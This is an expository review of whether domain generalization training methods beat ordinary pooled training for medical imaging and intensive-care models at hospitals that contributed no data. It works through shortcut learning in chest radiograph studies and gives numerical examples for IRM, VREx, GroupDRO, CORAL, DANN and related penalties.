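# Domain generalization algorithms versus ordinary training on held-out hospitals

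## Hospital shortcuts, held-out hospitals and domain generalization

Medical prediction models estimate a diagnosis or an outcome from a patient's images or records. Developers usually train them on data from a few hospitals, and the models are often less accurate at other hospitals. One suspected cause is that they rely on shortcuts, such as signs of where an image came from, instead of signs of disease. Domain generalization algorithms are training methods designed to prevent this. They are usually compared with ordinary training, which pools the data from all the available hospitals and minimizes the average error.

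In a well-known early study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems: the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained an image-classifying neural network on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on both together, and kept all the Indiana images for testing. The share of radiographs labeled "pneumonia" was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

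Each network's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained network scored 0.931 on new patients from the two hospital systems it was trained on, and 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

A separate network, trained only to identify the hospital system an image came from, was correct for 99.95% of NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. But the network did not need the token, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty.

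A network that recognizes a Mount Sinai image can raise its pneumonia estimate without regard to the lungs, and can score much higher on a pooled test set by doing so. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and it reached an AUC of 0.861. Nearly three quarters of all positive–negative pairs in the pooled test set match a Mount Sinai positive with an NIH negative, and the rule ranks all of them correctly. It misranks the fewer than 2% of pairs that match an NIH positive with a Mount Sinai negative. The remaining quarter are ties within one hospital, which count half, so the total is about 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86.

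*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a widely read essay, describes the network in this case as predicting reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". That somewhat overstates the results. Within a single hospital system, where knowing the system is no help, the joint network still scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Indiana's 0.815 is no lower than either. The gap between 0.931 on the pooled test and 0.815 in Indiana therefore mostly reflects how much the pooled test inflated the network's score, and is poor evidence that the network detected pneumonia less well in Indiana than elsewhere.

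Another experiment in the same study tests more directly whether such shortcuts do harm. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. With a rate of 5% in both systems, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana score fell as the hospital became a better clue to pneumonia. But Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% intervals around its two scores (0.645–0.819 and 0.552–0.730) overlap.

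### Training on some hospitals, testing on another

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data, but not for a medical reason that holds elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues point out that testing on a random split of the same data cannot expose a shortcut, because it works just as well in the test split. They illustrate this with a toy network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. The network scores well at first, but its accuracy falls to chance when the experimenters move the shapes, because it relied on position rather than shape.

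A *domain* is a hospital, hospital database or region whose data is treated as one unit. A *held-out hospital* is one that contributes no data to training or to the choice of model.

The technical name for ordinary training is *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, give the standard definition. From n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, choose the predictor f with the smallest average loss,

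(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures the error on one example. With several hospitals, ERM pools their examples and pays no attention to which hospital each came from. Nothing in the formula discourages a shortcut that lowers the average.

*Domain generalization* means training a model on several domains so that it performs well on an unseen one, without using any data from that domain. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) define the goal as finding the model f that minimizes the largest expected loss over all possible environments, including those nobody has sampled. No experiment can measure that maximum, so researchers report the loss at one or a few held-out hospitals, which is much weaker evidence. Because the new hospital supplies no data, every algorithm has to assume that something stays the same from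 one hospital to the next, and the algorithms differ in what they assume.

Domain generalization differs from *domain adaptation* in using no data from the target hospital. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the developer has unlabelled data from that hospital, such as radiographs without diagnoses, and can adjust the model to them. Transfer learning uses labelled cases from the target hospital. Both may be sensible ways to deploy a model, but success with either is not evidence that a method works at a hospital that contributed no data.

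Many comparisons also include an *oracle model*, which is trained on data from the test hospital. Zhang and colleagues trained two with ERM, one on the test hospital alone and one on pooled data from all hospitals, including the test hospital. They use the oracles' lead over plain ERM as a rough measure of how distinct the test hospital is, and the oracles' score as an informal ceiling. They note that an oracle can learn the test hospital's own shortcuts, so this ceiling is not shortcut-free.

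### Why a score changes at a new hospital

A model's score on a held-out hospital can drop for reasons other than a broken shortcut. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) classify the differences between hospitals by which link between patient, image and label has changed, and most of their categories don't involve shortcuts.

The images may differ because scanners, settings or processing software differ, which Castro and colleagues call acquisition shift. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) measured its effect by splitting one large Brazilian hospital's chest radiographs by scanner manufacturer. When a network trained to detect signs of an enlarged heart on one manufacturer's images was tested on the other's, its AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.801. In the opposite direction, it fell from 0.898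 to 0.880. Even this design may not completely isolate the scanner's effect, because hospitals do not assign patients to machines at random. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used equipment from different manufacturers, and pneumonia rates among their portable radiographs were 41.1% and 32.8%, respectively.

Hospitals may also differ in their patients. Most Mount Sinai radiographs came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana radiographs came from outpatients. If a disease looks different in the new population, Castro and colleagues see no way to correct for this without strong assumptions about how its appearance changes. They expect a well-fitted model to carry over when only the mix of patients changes and the label is derived from the image, provided that the training data covered the kinds of patients in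 the new population.

If sick patients look the same at every hospital, and so do healthy ones, a change in prevalence does not change AUROC within a hospital, because AUROC only compares positives with negatives. It does change how many alarms are false, and it makes predicted probabilities too high or too low. Reweighting or recalibrating the outputs can often correct this. But *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that recalibration assumes no other shift is present, and that a change in the images can alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence.

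Hospitals also apply different labelling rules. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist explicitly mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at NIH or in Indiana. A model can then score lower because it follows the rule it learned, and no training method can correct for a rule that is unknown during training. Labelling differences can also raise scores. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a chest radiograph competition, precision scores were higher on the external NIH test set than on the internal Spanish one. The organizers had enriched the NIH set with screened cases that radiologists confirmed, its images were brighter on average, and its labels came from a different process. They declined to interpret the higher scores as successful generalization.

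The remaining explanation is a broken shortcut, and DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) made an unusually careful case for one in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained a model the way several early COVID-19 detectors had been trained, with positive radiographs from publications and websites and negative ones from NIH, and it lost half its predictive performance on data from Spain. Labelling could also have explained the drop, because images chosen for publication probably show clearer disease. They therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained. When they swapped left–right markers between positive and negative images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches.

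The same study suggests that outside testing can miss some shortcuts. Networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and the COVID-19 models relied on a difference in patient positioning that was also present in both. A shortcut that works at the new hospital doesn't lower the model's score there, so the test won't reveal it. The concern still applies to later datasets and models. When Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, hid the clinically relevant parts of the images, every model trained on the Spanish dataset PadChest still scored above chance.

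Invariance methods are domain generalization algorithms that push a model to treat all training hospitals alike. Of the causes discussed here, they are meant to address only the broken shortcut. Acquisition shift is a partial exception, since Castro and colleagues mention representations that do not vary with the domain for it. However, they place that work under domain adaptation, where images from the new hospital are available. An invariance method has no information about a scanner or labelling rule that is absent from the training hospitals.

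### How far chest radiograph models fall

In a broad recent measurement, Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network architectures on each of four public datasets and tested every model on all four. The datasets were MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, ChestX-ray14 from NIH and PadChest. Beside AUROC they reported AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on how many of the flagged patients are truly ill. The results for one architecture, DenseNet161, averaged over six labels, were these (AUROC / AUPRC):

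| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.848 / 0.585 | 0.561 / 0.174 | 0.550 / 0.185 | 0.766 / 0.405 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.501 / 0.163 | 0.879 / 0.670 | 0.478 / 0.157 | 0.490 / 0.172 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.516 / 0.182 | 0.652 / 0.218 | 0.921 / 0.770 | 0.723 / 0.247 |
| PadChest | 0.646 / 0.206 | 0.578 / 0.188 | 0.814 / 0.559 | 0.944 / 0.822 |

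Rafferty and Rajan observe that AUPRC fell further and more often than AUROC. So did F1, which combines precision and recall at one fixed decision threshold. They conclude that the change of dataset hurts calibration and the retrieval of positive cases more than it hurts ranking. That fits pairs such as ChestX-ray14 to PadChest, where the model keeps a good part of its ranking ability but loses most of its AUPRC. It doesn't fit the MIMIC-CXR row well, because both measures are at chance level there and AUPRC fell further only because it started further above chance. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC, averaged over six labels, of about one in six.

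Other groups have found much smaller losses. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) reports that, in the best case it compared, a model's AUROC fell from 0.793 on MIMIC-CXR to 0.783 on ChestX-ray14, the same pair of datasets on which Rafferty and Rajan's DenseNet161 scored below chance. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a related network on NIH data, and its AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. At two hospitals in Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because panels of five radiologists had labelled those images, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from reports. Decision thresholds still transferred poorly. At Stanford, the network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 0.424 to 0.008, although it still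 ranked those patients reasonably well.

Rafferty and Rajan ran each model with a single random seed, so some of their near-chance scores may be due more to their set-up than to the hospitals. It is safer to conclude that the performance loss ranges from almost nothing to nearly everything, depending on the datasets, the model and the measure. The source of an image is still as recognizable as it was in 2018. Rafferty and Rajan's classifier, trained to identify the dataset from the image alone, reached an average sensitivity of 0.985.

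Models can therefore learn shortcuts, and methods built to ignore hospital-specific signals should have shortcuts to remove. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that these methods did not consistently beat ERM on medical images from unseen sites. The methods may have left the shortcuts in place. They may also have removed them where the drop in performance came from scanners, patients or labels, or where the shortcut still worked at the new hospital and removing it hurt as much as it helped. Or ERM may hardly have used the shortcut to begin with. When a method scores no better than ERM at a new hospital, it is hard to tell from the scores alone whether ERM relied on shortcuts or whether the method removed them.

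## How each family of algorithms tries to ignore the hospital

Domain generalization algorithms are given the name of the hospital that each training example came from, but not a list of shortcuts to avoid. Most of them minimize the same average error as ordinary training plus an invariance penalty, a term that grows when some chosen quantity differs between the training hospitals. The penalty discourages only shortcuts that change this quantity from one hospital to the next, so the trained model will keep any others.

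In the formulas, the risk Rₑ(f) is the average loss of model f on the training examples from hospital e, and m is the number of training hospitals. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz split a network into two parts, f = w∘φ. The featurizer φ turns an input x into a vector φ(x), called the representation, and the classifier w turns that vector into a prediction.

### A scanner marker at two hospitals

Suppose Hospitals A and B contribute equal numbers of chest radiographs, and half the patients at each have the disease. Some images carry a scanner marker. The marker agrees with the label (present in a diseased patient, absent in a healthy one) in 90% of cases at A and 80% at B. A true radiological finding agrees with the label in 75% of cases at both. A real network could combine the two, but this model must rely on one to keep the arithmetic short.

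| Model relies on | Error at A | Error at B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Finding | 25% | 25% | 25% |

These proportions come from Colored MNIST, a test that Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). The task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts the label at most 75% of the time, and then color the digits so that color predicts it better. Color stands in for the marker and shape for the finding.

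For several hospitals, ERM's loss can be written as

L_ERM(f) = (1/m) Σₑ Rₑ(f),

which equals the pooled average when the hospitals contribute equally. With 15% error against 25%, ERM selects the marker. This isn't a failure of optimization, because on new patients from A and B the marker model really is the better one. Nor would it help to collect more images from B, since the marker's pooled error always lies between 10% and 20%.

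### Training for the worst hospital

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, replaces the average with a maximum. It looks for the model with the smallest

maxₑ Rₑ(f).

The maximum is awkward to optimize directly. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of training methods on intensive care data, describes the usual procedure. The software minimizes a weighted sum Σₑ qₑRₑ(f), where the weights qₑ are non-negative and add up to one. After each step it multiplies every qₑ by exp(ηRₑ) and rescales them, so the hospital with the highest loss gets more weight. The number η sets how fast the weights change.

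The marker's worst error is 20% and the finding's is 25%, so GroupDRO also selects the marker. Arjovsky and colleagues show more generally that, under mild technical conditions, a solution to the worst-case problem also satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing some weighted average of the training risks. GroupDRO is therefore close to ERM with chosen weights, and any weighted average of the marker's 10% and 20% errors is below the finding's 25%. GroupDRO would drop the marker only if it failed in more than 25% of cases at one or more training hospitals.

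What GroupDRO selects depends on how the groups are defined. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, define a group as a combination of the label and the confounding variable. In the example, that would put diseased patients without the marker in their own group, where the marker model is always wrong. If the finding's errors are unrelated to the marker, its error is 25% in every group, so GroupDRO would now select the finding. On their version of Colored MNIST, GroupDRO with such groups reached an average accuracy of 66.1%, against 33.0% for ERM. But someone must first identify the shortcut and record it for every image, because a hospital's name doesn't supply that information.

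### Penalizing unequal risks

VREx, or variance risk extrapolation, comes from Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*. Its loss is

L_VREx(f) = (1/m) Σₑ Rₑ(f) + λ Var(R₁(f), …, R_m(f)),

where Var is the variance of the risks across the training hospitals and λ ≥ 0 is the penalty weight. A model that is much more accurate at one hospital than at another pays for the difference.

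If risk is measured as error, the marker's two risks are 0.10 and 0.20. Each is 0.05 from their mean of 0.15, so the variance is 0.05² = 0.0025. The finding's risks are both 0.25, so their variance is zero. The VREx objective is therefore 0.15 + 0.0025λ for the marker and 0.25 for the finding, and VREx switches to the finding only when λ exceeds 40. Networks usually train on log loss, which also depends on how confident each prediction is. A model that uses the marker can then reduce its variance by making less confident predictions, which raises the threshold to about 45.

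The threshold also depends on how the formula is written. Krueger and colleagues add the risks instead of averaging them, which raises the threshold in this example from 40 to 80. A weight of 50 would remove the marker if the risks are averaged but keep it if they are added. *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020), by Xie, Ye and colleagues, proposes a close variant that, according to Zhang and colleagues, uses the standard deviation instead of the variance. The marker's standard deviation is 0.05, so with averaged risks a weight just above 2 is enough to remove it.

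Krueger and colleagues argue that equalizing the risks at A and B can help elsewhere because future hospitals may differ in the same direction as the training hospitals do, but by more. A second, worst-case version of their method allows negative weights on the hospitals, though the weights must still add up to one. With weights of 1.5 on B and −0.5 on A, the marker's error becomes 1.5 × 20% − 0.5 × 10% = 25%, which corresponds to an imaginary hospital where the marker agrees with the label in only 75% of cases. With any further extrapolation, the finding has the lower error. GroupDRO covers only mixtures of A and B, which don't include such a hospital.

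VREx has to remove whatever makes the model more accurate at one hospital than at another, which can include medically useful signals. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that it does not distinguish a poorly fitted model from noisier data. Suppose the labels are less reliable at B, so the finding agrees with them in 80% of cases at A and 70% at B. Its average error is still 25%, but the variance of its error between hospitals is now 0.0025, the same as the marker's. No penalty weight, however large, would then give the finding a lower VREx loss than the marker.

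### Requiring the same best classifier everywhere

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) imposes a condition on the representation. One classifier must be the best possible at every training hospital at once:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ) over φ and w, subject to w ∈ argmin_v Rₑ(v∘φ) for every hospital e.

Here v is any alternative classifier, and argmin_v is the set of classifiers with the lowest risk at hospital e for the given representation. For squared error and log loss, Arjovsky and colleagues show that the constraint is equivalent to requiring that patients with the same representation have the same expected label at every hospital.

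The marker fails this condition. A patient whose image carries it has a 90% chance of disease at A and an 80% chance at B, so the best prediction differs between the hospitals. A patient with the finding has a 75% chance at both. IRM therefore rejects the marker, although the marker model is more accurate at both hospitals. This result depends on a loss that rewards correct probabilities. If the risk were the error rate, the marker would pass, because the rule "call it disease when the marker is present" would be the best use of the marker at both hospitals.

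The constrained problem is hard to solve because every candidate representation requires a separate optimization at each hospital. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a version they call IRMv1, and this is the one that benchmarks usually run:

L_IRMv1(φ) = Σₑ [ Rₑ(φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·φ)‖² ], with the gradient evaluated at w = 1.

In this version, φ is the whole network and outputs the prediction score. The classifier is a single dummy number w, fixed at 1, that multiplies the score. ∇_w is the gradient with respect to w, the rate at which the risk at hospital e would change if all the scores were scaled up or down, and ‖·‖² is its squared length. The penalty is zero if no rescaling would lower the risk at any hospital.

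With the marker, ERM predicts with 85% confidence, halfway between the best levels for the two hospitals. More confidence would lower the risk at A, and less would lower the risk at B. The two gradients are about −0.087 and +0.087, and their squares add up to 0.015. With the finding and 75% confidence, both gradients are zero. The log loss summed over both hospitals is 0.845 for the marker and 1.125 for the finding, so IRMv1 switches to the finding at a penalty weight of roughly 20. The original problem had no such threshold because it required the condition to hold exactly, while IRMv1 only penalizes violations.

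The gradient test is also weaker than the condition it replaces. A network that outputs zero for every patient has no penalty, and only the ordinary risk term rules it out. Arjovsky and colleagues leave open whether the two terms together rule out all other non-invariant predictors. Later theoretical work, discussed in the next section, found cases where IRM fails.

IRM tolerates some differences in noise that VREx does not. If the outcome is a measurement and only the scatter around its expected value differs between hospitals, the best prediction stays the same. This tolerance helps little with a yes-or-no diagnosis. If the finding agrees with the label in 80% of cases at A and 70% at B, the probability of disease given the finding also differs, and IRM would reject the finding along with the marker. Differences in labelling rules, such as the looser definition of pneumonia at Mount Sinai,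 can therefore lead IRM to reject sound medical evidence.

On Colored MNIST, these methods perform much as the arithmetic predicts. Color agrees with the label in only 10% of test cases, and ERM's accuracy was 17.1%, compared with 66.9% for IRM. Krueger and colleagues report 68.7% for VREx and 22.3% for training on the worst environment, the objective behind GroupDRO. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that these earlier studies chose their settings using data from the test environment. The results therefore show that a suitable penalty weight exists, but finding it without test data is harder.

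### Matching the distribution of features

Another family compares the hospitals' representations rather than their risks. The reasoning is that if φ(x) has the same distribution at every hospital, it cannot carry information about the hospital.

CORAL, for correlation alignment, compares averages and covariances. Rockenschaub and colleagues give the form used in benchmarks:

L_CORAL(f) = L_ERM(f) + γ Σ_(e,e′) ( ‖μₑ − μₑ′‖ + ‖Cₑ − Cₑ′‖²_F ).

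The sum runs over all pairs of training hospitals. For hospital e, μₑ is the average representation and Cₑ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The first pair of bars measures the distance between two averages, and ‖·‖²_F sums the squared differences between the entries of two matrices. γ is the penalty weight.

Sun and Saenko (2016) designed the method in *Deep CORAL* for domain adaptation, where the penalty can pull the target hospital's features toward those of the training hospitals. In domain generalization, it can only align the training hospitals with one another. Their formula also had no term for the averages, and it divided the covariance term by 4d², where d is the number of features. With 1,000 features, the divisor is four million, which is another reason not to compare penalty weights across papers.

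In the example, the marker appears in 90% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones at hospital A, and in 80% and 20% at hospital B. Half the patients at each hospital are diseased, so the marker appears in half the images at both. Coded as 0 or 1, it has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 at both hospitals. CORAL's penalty is therefore zero, whatever the weight, and the ERM term then selects the marker. The hospitals differ in how strongly the marker is linked to disease, which a penalty that doesn't use the labels cannot detect.

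A more thorough comparison of distributions would not change this. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) lists as a limitation that CORAL captures only variances and covariances (second-order statistics). The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) searches a large family of smooth functions of the representation for the one whose average differs most between two hospitals, and the size of that difference is the penalty. But if a yes-or-no feature is equally common at both hospitals, its distribution is the same at both, so every such function of it has the same average and MMD is also zero.

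Unequal disease rates create the opposite problem. A finding that agrees with the pneumonia label in 75% of cases at both Mount Sinai and NIH would appear in about 42% of Mount Sinai images and 26% of NIH images, because their pneumonia rates are 34.2% and 1.2%. Distribution matching penalizes that difference and pushes the network to discard a valid medical sign.

Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point with one environment where 50% of cases are positive and another where 90% are. Matching forces the model to call the same share positive in both. They conclude that accuracy in the second environment can be at most 20%, but that looks too low. A model that calls 50% of cases positive could be right about all of those and about the 10% that are negative, for an accuracy of 60%. That is still poor, since ordinary training on the first environment could have worked perfectly.

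### Training against a hospital detector

DANN, the domain-adversarial neural network, has the same goal as CORAL and MMD but learns its measure of difference during training. A second, smaller network, the discriminator, is trained to predict the hospital from φ(x) by minimizing its own classification loss. The featurizer is trained to minimize the average prediction loss minus λ times the discriminator's loss, which favors features that make the hospital harder to predict.

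Gradient reversal lets the featurizer and discriminator train in a single pass. Training adjusts a network by sending gradients backward from the loss through each layer. The discriminator's gradient passes through the discriminator as usual, but the software multiplies it by −λ where it enters the featurizer, so the resulting adjustment makes the hospital harder to recognize instead of easier. Ideally, training ends with a representation from which the discriminator can only guess the hospital.

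That standard is hard to meet for radiographs because Zech and colleagues' network could identify the source of an NIH image from most of its regions individually. DANN can also meet the standard without removing the shortcut. In the example, the marker is equally common at A and B, so a discriminator that receives only the marker is right half the time. It produces no useful gradient to reverse, so training doesn't remove the marker.

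The class-conditional version compares hospitals separately for each label. It tries to make P(φ(x) | y) the same everywhere, so that diseased patients at A have the same distribution of features as diseased patients at B, and likewise for healthy patients. The marker appears in 90% of diseased patients' images at A and 80% at B, and in 10% and 20% of healthy patients' images. The finding appears in 75% of diseased patients and 25% of healthy patients at both hospitals. Class-conditional matching therefore favors the finding over the marker if the matching term has a large enough weight. But the signal is faint, because a discriminator given the label and the marker can identify the hospital at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

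Conditioning on the label also removes the problem with disease rates, but it assumes that disease looks alike everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the approach fails if, for example, the mix of digits within a class changes between environments. The medical equivalent is a difference in severity. A finding that is more common in severe pneumonia would appear in a larger share of positive cases among Mount Sinai's unstable inpatients than among outpatients elsewhere, and class-conditional matching would penalize the model for using it.

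Medina and colleagues found the reverse of the order that the marker example predicts. On their version of Colored MNIST, plain DANN reached an average accuracy of 67.3%, MMD 65.4% and CORAL 63.6%, while class-conditional DANN reached 35.3% and varied widely between runs. This may be because they decided when to stop training using a score that included accuracy in the worst group of label and color, which favors networks that happen not to rely on color. A network partway through training also may not have reached the optimum that the arithmetic describes. The example shows what each penalty can distinguish in principle, but it predicts the result of a particular training run less reliably.

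### Fishr, IGA and meta-learning

For each hospital, Fishr computes how much the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's weights varies from patient to patient, and it penalizes differences in that variance between hospitals. In the example, for a one-weight classifier trained on log loss, the variance is 0.09 at A and 0.16 at B when the classifier uses the marker, and 0.1875 at both when it uses the finding, so Fishr penalizes using the marker but not the finding.

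Zhang and colleagues describe the goal of IGA, a gradient-alignment method, as a representation that leaves the label independent of the hospital. Ideally, this representation excludes the marker, as in IRM, because the chance of disease given the marker depends on the hospital.

MLDG, or meta-learning for domain generalization, repeatedly sets aside some training hospitals to stand in for the unseen one. It takes a trial step that lowers the loss at the remaining hospitals, measures the loss at those set aside, and updates the model to reduce both. In the example, a step at A toward relying on the marker also lowers the error at B, so MLDG does not penalize using the marker.

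### What happens at a third hospital

A third hospital, C, contributes no training data, and the marker there agrees with the label in only 10% of cases. Perhaps its staff use the marked scanner for routine checks and send sicker patients elsewhere. The marker model, which had an average error of 15% at A and B, is wrong in 90% of cases at C. The finding model is wrong in 25%, as before. For a single yes-or-no sign with these symmetrical rates, the AUROC equals the share of cases in which the sign agrees with the label, so the marker model scores 0.10 at C and the finding model 0.75.

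Invariance methods are meant for hospitals like this one, and the result depends heavily on the 10% figure. The two models would perform equally well if the marker agreed with the label in 75% of cases. If it agreed in 85% of cases at C, the finding model would trail by ten percentage points, even though its training had removed the shortcut as intended.

ERM's choice also depended on C being left out of the training set. If C had contributed as many images as A and B, the marker's average error would have been (10% + 20% + 90%) / 3 = 40%, and ERM would have chosen the finding without any penalty. Adding a sufficiently different hospital to the training set can therefore have the same effect as using an invariance method. Rockenschaub and colleagues similarly suggest, for intensive care data, that training on more hospitals makes it more likely that a new hospital will resemble one of them.

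### A small penalty weight restores ordinary training

When the penalty weight is zero, VREx, IRMv1, CORAL, MMD, DANN and Fishr all minimize the ERM loss. GroupDRO has no penalty weight, but if η is zero, its hospital weights never change and it also minimizes the average loss over hospitals. A positive penalty weight can still produce the ERM model. In the marker example, VREx does so at every weight up to 40. A developer who set the weight to 30 could truthfully report having trained with VREx, but the model would rely entirely on the marker.

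Researchers usually choose the penalty weight by trying several values and keeping the model that does best on validation patients from the training hospitals. At A and B, the marker model has 15% error on those patients and the alternative has 25%, so this procedure would select a weight below 40 and defeat the purpose of the penalty. Holding out one hospital at a time for validation wouldn't help, because with only two hospitals, each trial trains on just one. There are then no differences between hospitals to penalize, and every weight yields the same marker model.

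Zhang and colleagues varied the weight in a model that predicts deaths in American intensive care units. The smallest weights, which made the loss equivalent to ERM, gave the best results in the held-out region, and enforcing invariance strongly could do significant harm. The experiment shows why careful tuning may lead back to ERM, but it doesn't test shortcut removal, because ERM already matched the oracle models in that region and there was little to repair.

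Rockenschaub and colleagues instead drew the penalty weights for CORAL, VREx and Fishr from between 100 and 10,000, so the search could not switch the penalty off. If a benchmark allows weights near zero, a method may tie with ERM only because tuning removed the penalty. Excluding those weights can leave a method well below ERM even where a smaller weight would have matched it. A reported score is therefore hard to interpret unless the range of weights searched and the weight chosen are also reported.

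## When theory says invariance training can beat ordinary training

An invariant predictor uses only evidence that relates to disease in the same way at every hospital. Ignoring a useful shortcut lowers accuracy at the training hospitals, so the method is worthwhile only if it gains more accuracy at the new hospital than it loses at those. This requires the shortcut to be much weaker or reversed at the new hospital, while the remaining evidence still predicts disease. The training hospitals also have to differ enough to expose the shortcut, with enough patients for the penalty to detect the difference. Methods that match representations also need disease rates to be similar across hospitals. Hospital data rarely meets all these conditions, and developers cannot check some of them without data from the new hospital.

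### When ordinary training is right to use a shortcut

If the new hospital has the same correlations as the pooled training hospitals, ERM with enough data finds the model with the lowest possible error there, and a penalty that changes the model can only raise that error. With few patients, a penalty might still help, but by reducing overfitting rather than by removing a shortcut.

*DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how enrolment can create a shortcut. Disease status and a background factor, such as age group, each take the value +1 or −1. The training hospital enrols mostly older patients and younger controls, so the two values match in 90% of cases. A physiological measurement equals their sum plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A rule that subtracts the background factor from the measurement and takes the sign of the result misclassifies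 2.3% of people at any hospital. A rule that uses only the background factor misclassifies 10% at the training hospital and 90% at a hospital where the enrolment pattern is reversed.

ERM would follow neither rule, because the best predictor for the training hospital combines the corrected measurement with the background factor. That predictor has an error of 1.2%, so it beats the invariant rule at any new hospital with the same enrolment pattern. If the pattern reverses, its error rises to 6.7% and the invariant rule does better. Their errors are equal when the background factor matches disease status in about 74% of cases, so ERM still does better if the shortcut weakens moderately, say from 90% to 80%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that enrolment at the target hospital can itself be useful evidence.

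The choice of method hardly matters under covariate shift, where the mix of patients differs between hospitals but the chance of disease given the whole input is the same. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, prove that ERM and IRM then approach the same solution and need similar numbers of examples. But when a shortcut is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it, ERM keeps using the shortcut even with unlimited data, while IRM can come close to the invariant predictor. A portable scanner that staff use because a patient is very ill would be such a shortcut.

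### How many hospitals are needed

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) calculates how many training hospitals invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs. In its model, each patient has a label, some invariant features and d shortcut features. The invariant features relate to the label in the same way at every hospital, while the average value of each shortcut feature depends on both the label and the hospital. There are E training hospitals, each with unlimited patients.

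If everything is linear, IRM's solution ignores all the shortcuts when the number of training hospitals, E, exceeds the dimension of the shortcut features, d, and the hospitals differ in a sufficiently general way. When E ≤ d, its solution relies on shortcuts and has a lower error at the training hospitals than the invariant predictor does.

The reason is that shortcuts can compensate for one another. Suppose that in diseased patients one shortcut averages +1 at Hospital A and +0.5 at Hospital B, and another averages +0.5 at A and +1 at B. Healthy patients have the opposite averages, and each value has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each shortcut varies between the hospitals, but their sum averages +1.5 in diseased patients at both, with the same spread, so it looks perfectly invariant. None of the invariance penalties in the previous section would discourage a model that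 uses only this sum, which classifies 86% of patients correctly at A and B. At a new hospital where the first shortcut averages −1 in diseased patients and the second +0.5, the model classifies only 36% correctly.

The training hospitals have to be diverse as well as numerous. A third hospital where both shortcuts average +1 would show that their sum is not invariant, because the sum would average +2 there. But a third hospital where both average +0.75 would add no new information, because it lies halfway between A and B.

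Benchmarks with two to four training sources probably have far fewer than the theory requires. Zhang and colleagues trained their chest radiograph models on two sources, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and their intensive care models on three American regions. In the linear model, two sources can rule out one shortcut feature and four can rule out three. Radiographs differ in side markers, positioning, beam direction, scanner and processing software, and each of these may involve several features. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more shortcut features than training sources.

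The original IRM paper required more environments, and the number grew with the number of parameters in the representation. Arjovsky and colleagues called this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. But Colored MNIST has only one shortcut, the color, so two environments already exceed the threshold, and success there is weak evidence about radiographs.

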